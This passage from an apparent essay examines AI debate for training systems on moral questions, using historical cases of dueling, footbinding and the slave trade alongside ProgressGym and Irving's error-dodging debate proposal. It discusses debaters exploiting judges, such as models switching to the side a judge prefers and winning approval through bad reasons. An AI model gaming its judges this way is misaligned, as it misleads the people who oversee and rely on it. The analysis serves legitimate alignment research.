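| Acceptance by the judges | Wide, at least in private | Unknown, probably mixed | Slight, with some unease |
| Action | Duels continue | Most families still bind | The trade continues |
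| Likely verdict | Wrong | The custom is wrong, but a father may follow it | Permissible |
| What a debate could add | Very little | Corrected facts about health | The argument itself, for judges who had not heard it |

Training would make the 1780 result worse. Suppose 70 of the 100 members vote for Bob, so defending the trade earns a reward of 0.7 and condemning it earns 0.3. With enough training, the system would learn to defend the trade nearly always, not 70 percent of the time, because that earns the higher reward. Its answers would then barely reflect the doubts of the other 30 members.

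People might then ask the system for moral advice and become surer of what they already believed. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this danger value lock-in. They argue that AI systems trained on one period's preferences can entrench its moral blind spots, including ones nobody has recognized yet.

### What the system would learn from winning

Even when the judges reach the right verdict, the system may learn a bad reason for it. Appiah thinks ridicule did more than morality to end dueling. If he is right, Alice might do best before the peers of 1829 by telling them that shop assistants now fight duels. She would win, and the verdict would be correct, but the training would also reinforce the idea that a gentleman should avoid whatever shop assistants do. The system might then apply that idea when asked whether a gentleman may work for a living.

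Appiah's willingness to accept wrong reasons makes sense for a reformer trying to end one practice, but it is risky for a developer whose system will go on to answer other questions.

Whether Alice wins before the peers therefore depends on their honor world as well as her argument, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Debaters can exploit this, as models did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* when they switched to the side a judge would like. Appiah sees a similar weakness in honor, which tempts people to seek respect for its own sake, although it is "almost never worthy of respect to do something in order to gain respect". A debate reward creates the same temptation because debaters earn it by winning the judge's approval, whether or not their argument deserves it.

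### Verdicts, conduct and honor

Rewarding a system for its verdicts doesn't ensure that it acts on them. A system might always say that forced labor is wrong and still buy from a supplier that uses it when placing orders for a company. Buhl and colleagues have a partial solution, although they designed it for AI research, not ethics. In their plan, debaters argue about a system's actions as well as its answers, for instance whether a step is the right one to take next, and training continues while the system is in use.

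This could bring a system's conduct closer to the judges' verdicts, but would also make the judges' code of conduct matter more. The peers of 1829 might have condemned dueling in general while approving each challenge a gentleman sent. A system trained on their judgments of actions would have learned the code they lived by, not the morality they professed. Rewarding an AI system also does not directly change human conduct.

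Although honor moved people when argument didn't, we shouldn't reward AI systems for siding with whatever is gaining honor. Such a reward would have favored footbinding when it was spreading from the court to ordinary families, and genital cutting among the Kikuyu once nationalists took up its defense. In Appiah's own account, honor is useful to morality only "when it can be aligned properly". A judge therefore still has to know which practices are wrong before anyone decides which ones to turn honor against. Honor can then help people accept the judge's conclusion.

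An appeal to honor can still be a legitimate argument when it gives the audience a reason, as the Pakistani lawyer did when she asked what kind of honor there is in killing an unarmed woman. Merely warning a judge that his friends will despise him for voting the wrong way gives him no reason to think the vote is wrong.

Appiah's idea of honor suggests a way to tell these apart. For him, someone with a sense of honor cares about losing the right to respect "whether anybody has noticed or not", as when Descartes blushes alone in his study. So we can ask whether an appeal to shame would still matter if nobody else ever found out. "Foreigners are laughing at us" fails this test, at least on its own. "We teach that the body should not be mutilated, and we mutilate our daughters" passes, because it points to a fact that violates a standard the listener already holds.

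An appeal can pass the test and still be wrong. A man can feel private shame for refusing a duel, even though the standard behind his shame is bad. The test removes social pressure from a debate but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Secret voting does much the same thing with less effort.

### How defenders of debate could reply

Defenders of debate can say that it needs only to produce verdicts, not to change behavior, so it is unfair to blame debate because gentlemen kept dueling after they had lost the argument. This is a good reply to the argument from Appiah's histories, and the dueling case supports it. But it doesn't help with the slave trade in 1780, when a debate would probably have reached the wrong verdict.

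Defenders of debate can also say that debaters can argue about appeals to honor, but an opponent exposes a bad reason only when the judge will reward doing so. If Alice tells the peers that dueling is vulgar, Bob can answer that vulgarity doesn't make an act wrong. That would often work, since Bob gains by exposing a bad reason. But Bob is defending dueling, so a judge who accepts his point may move toward the wrong verdict. And if both debaters know that the judge cares about vulgarity, Bob may do better by claiming that dueling is still aristocratic than by saying vulgarity is irrelevant.

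A more promising reply is that developers can choose better judges, or change the rules so that judges' mistakes matter less. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, though mostly for factual and technical questions.

### More judges, and judges from elsewhere

Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for the right number and type of judges. Weighted voting helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments but did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges. Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes, as with panels of identical models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 members of Parliament would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

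Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a related problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that current forms of debate may fail on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed, because those methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They are writing about AI safety research, but moral questions fit the description too.

Judges from different societies would be less likely to make the same mistakes, which would help a great deal with some practices. A Scottish judge in 1890 would probably have condemned footbinding without needing a debate, and a Chinese scholar who learned about Wellington's duel might have found it absurd. Both practices were local enough for outsiders to see them clearly. But slavery was so widespread that, on Davis's account, a panel drawn from every country in 1700 would have accepted it. As Anderson's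 account would predict, the people most likely to correct this mistake were the enslaved, and a panel chosen by country might not have included any.

Foreign judges also bring their own prejudices, and somebody has to decide how many seats each group gets. Before emancipation, a panel with one Barbados planter and one former slave would have reached a different verdict from a panel with ten planters and one former slave, whatever Alice and Bob said. More cautiously, developers could treat disagreement between groups as a warning and withhold the reward on those questions instead of letting the majority settle them. This would not catch a mistake that every group shared, but it would stop a system from learning to defend one group's custom as if it were obvious.

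### Allowing for the judges' mistakes

Irving (2025) proposes a different safeguard in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In his version of debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob can mark some kinds of question as ones judges get wrong, and replace the judge's answer with his own when the debate reaches one. He can mark only a small share of all questions, perhaps 1 percent. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of mistakes up to that size.

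Suppose Alice claims in 1780 that the slave trade is permissible. Her case depends on the judges' view that African lives count for little, so Bob marks questions about that view and defeats her, and the rule prevents a terrible verdict. But if Alice instead claims that the trade is wrong, Bob can mark the same questions and defeat her again. The developers get no verdict in either case, which is much better than a confident defense of the trade but doesn't help someone decide whether to buy sugar grown by slaves.

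Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty in a comment on the proposal, using a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Bob could mark every question about that program, because those questions would be a tiny share of the questions about all possible programs. Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer herself. Questions about slavery were also a small share of those anyone in 1780 might have asked a judge. Irving recognizes that the choice of questions matters, since trained debaters might steer judges toward unusual questions that the judges mostly get wrong.

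Dai also asked how anyone could know what share of mistakes to allow without ground truth. Irving gave two answers. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time will be more accurate, and comparing its answers with those of ordinary judges shows roughly how often the judges go wrong. Otherwise, developers can raise the share until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, which he admits "isn't amazing". The comparison with experts works poorly for slavery, because a developer in 1700 who wanted a better panel might have hired bishops, judges and philosophers, nearly all of whom would have accepted slavery.

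Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This works for mistakes we already know how to describe. A developer today could block appeals to a victim's race, because abolitionists and others spent two centuries explaining what is wrong with them.

### Evidence from practical trial

Anderson's idea of experiments in living suggests an addition to AI debate, though she doesn't propose it herself. Debaters could cite what happened when people tried living without a practice, and developers could check predictions that helped decide earlier debates.

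This would help most where a moral dispute depends on a prediction. Bob might tell Parliament in 1780 that no society that had kept slaves could do without them. Alice could answer that Philadelphia's Quakers no longer allowed members to own slaves. Bob would fairly reply that Pennsylvania doesn't grow sugar. But the debate would at least have moved from whether slavery is natural to whether growing sugar requires it, which judges could answer better.

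A trial doesn't settle how to judge its results. A judge who cared mainly about sugar would have agreed with the planters that emancipation had failed, and a debate that cited the trial would have made his mistake look better supported. Trials are also slow. Emancipation took years to show its effects, and training needs many thousands of verdicts, so developers would have to rely mostly on trials that people have already run.

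### Training on the record of moral change

Qiu and colleagues propose using history more directly, by training AI systems to follow or anticipate moral change instead of fixing them to the values of one period. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 models to stand in for the people of each of nine centuries, using texts written between 1221 and 2022, most of them in English. To compare the models' values, they asked them 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews, and summarized the answers as 19 numbers.

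Qiu and colleagues then set three challenges for training methods. In Follow, a system has to keep up with the values of each century. In Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the system also influences the simulated people, and the score depends on whether those people's values end up closer to later ones. They compared simple following, which retrains the system on each century's preferences, with forecasting, which retrains it on an estimate of future preferences.

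| Challenge | Full marks | Best score with following | Best score with forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

Forecasting did no better than following at predicting later values. The researchers call these results exploratory and tested only the smaller models. But the forecasting method seems to have a deeper problem. For each question, it scores a preference for one answer as +1 and a preference for the other as −1. Suppose people preferred the second answer in the seventeenth century and the first in the eighteenth. A straight line from −1 to +1 continues to +3 in the nineteenth, so the method trains the system three times as heavily on the first answer as it would for a score of +1.

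Suppose people gave the answer that accepts slavery in every century up to the eighteenth. The fitted line is flat, so the forecast is that they will go on accepting it. A curve fitted to identical values would also be flat. The method can extend a moral change that has started, but it can't predict the start of one. Recording what share of people gave each answer might help, since a few dissenters such as Woolman would then show up as a slight slope. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't explain how new moral concepts arise, which they think have been a major force in moral progress.

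Their measure of progress is also questionable. They try not to assume any direction for moral change, so they score a system by how close it comes to the values of later centuries, but this assumes that later values are better. An eighteenth-century system that anticipated the racial theories of the nineteenth would score somewhat higher for it. The measure also can't reveal a mistake that people still make today, because there is no later century to compare the last one with. The texts mostly record what people who could publish came to accept, not whether they were right to accept it.

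Qiu and colleagues planned to improve the historical models and add texts from more cultures. They also suggested that AI systems could help supply new moral concepts by doing moral philosophy. That might work, but someone would have to decide which of the new arguments were good, so the judge's mistakes would matter again.

The historical models might be more useful for testing debate than for forecasting. Researchers could have two debaters argue about the slave trade before a model of an eighteenth-century reader, then vary the rules and the mix of judges to see which versions lead to the verdict that the trade was wrong. We can be confident that this verdict is correct, so the test would have a known answer that the judge didn't already accept. Success on slavery alone would be weak evidence for a rule, but the rule would deserve more trust on open questions if it also worked for footbinding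 and dueling without condemning harmless customs.

The present models are not good enough for this. They are modern models given extra training on old texts, which a modern model had cleaned up and partly translated into current English. Qiu and colleagues print an answer in which their thirteenth-century model says that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God. A thirteenth-century English subject would probably not have described his own king this way. A judge built like this might condemn the slave trade only because its training included the nineteenth century's arguments against it.
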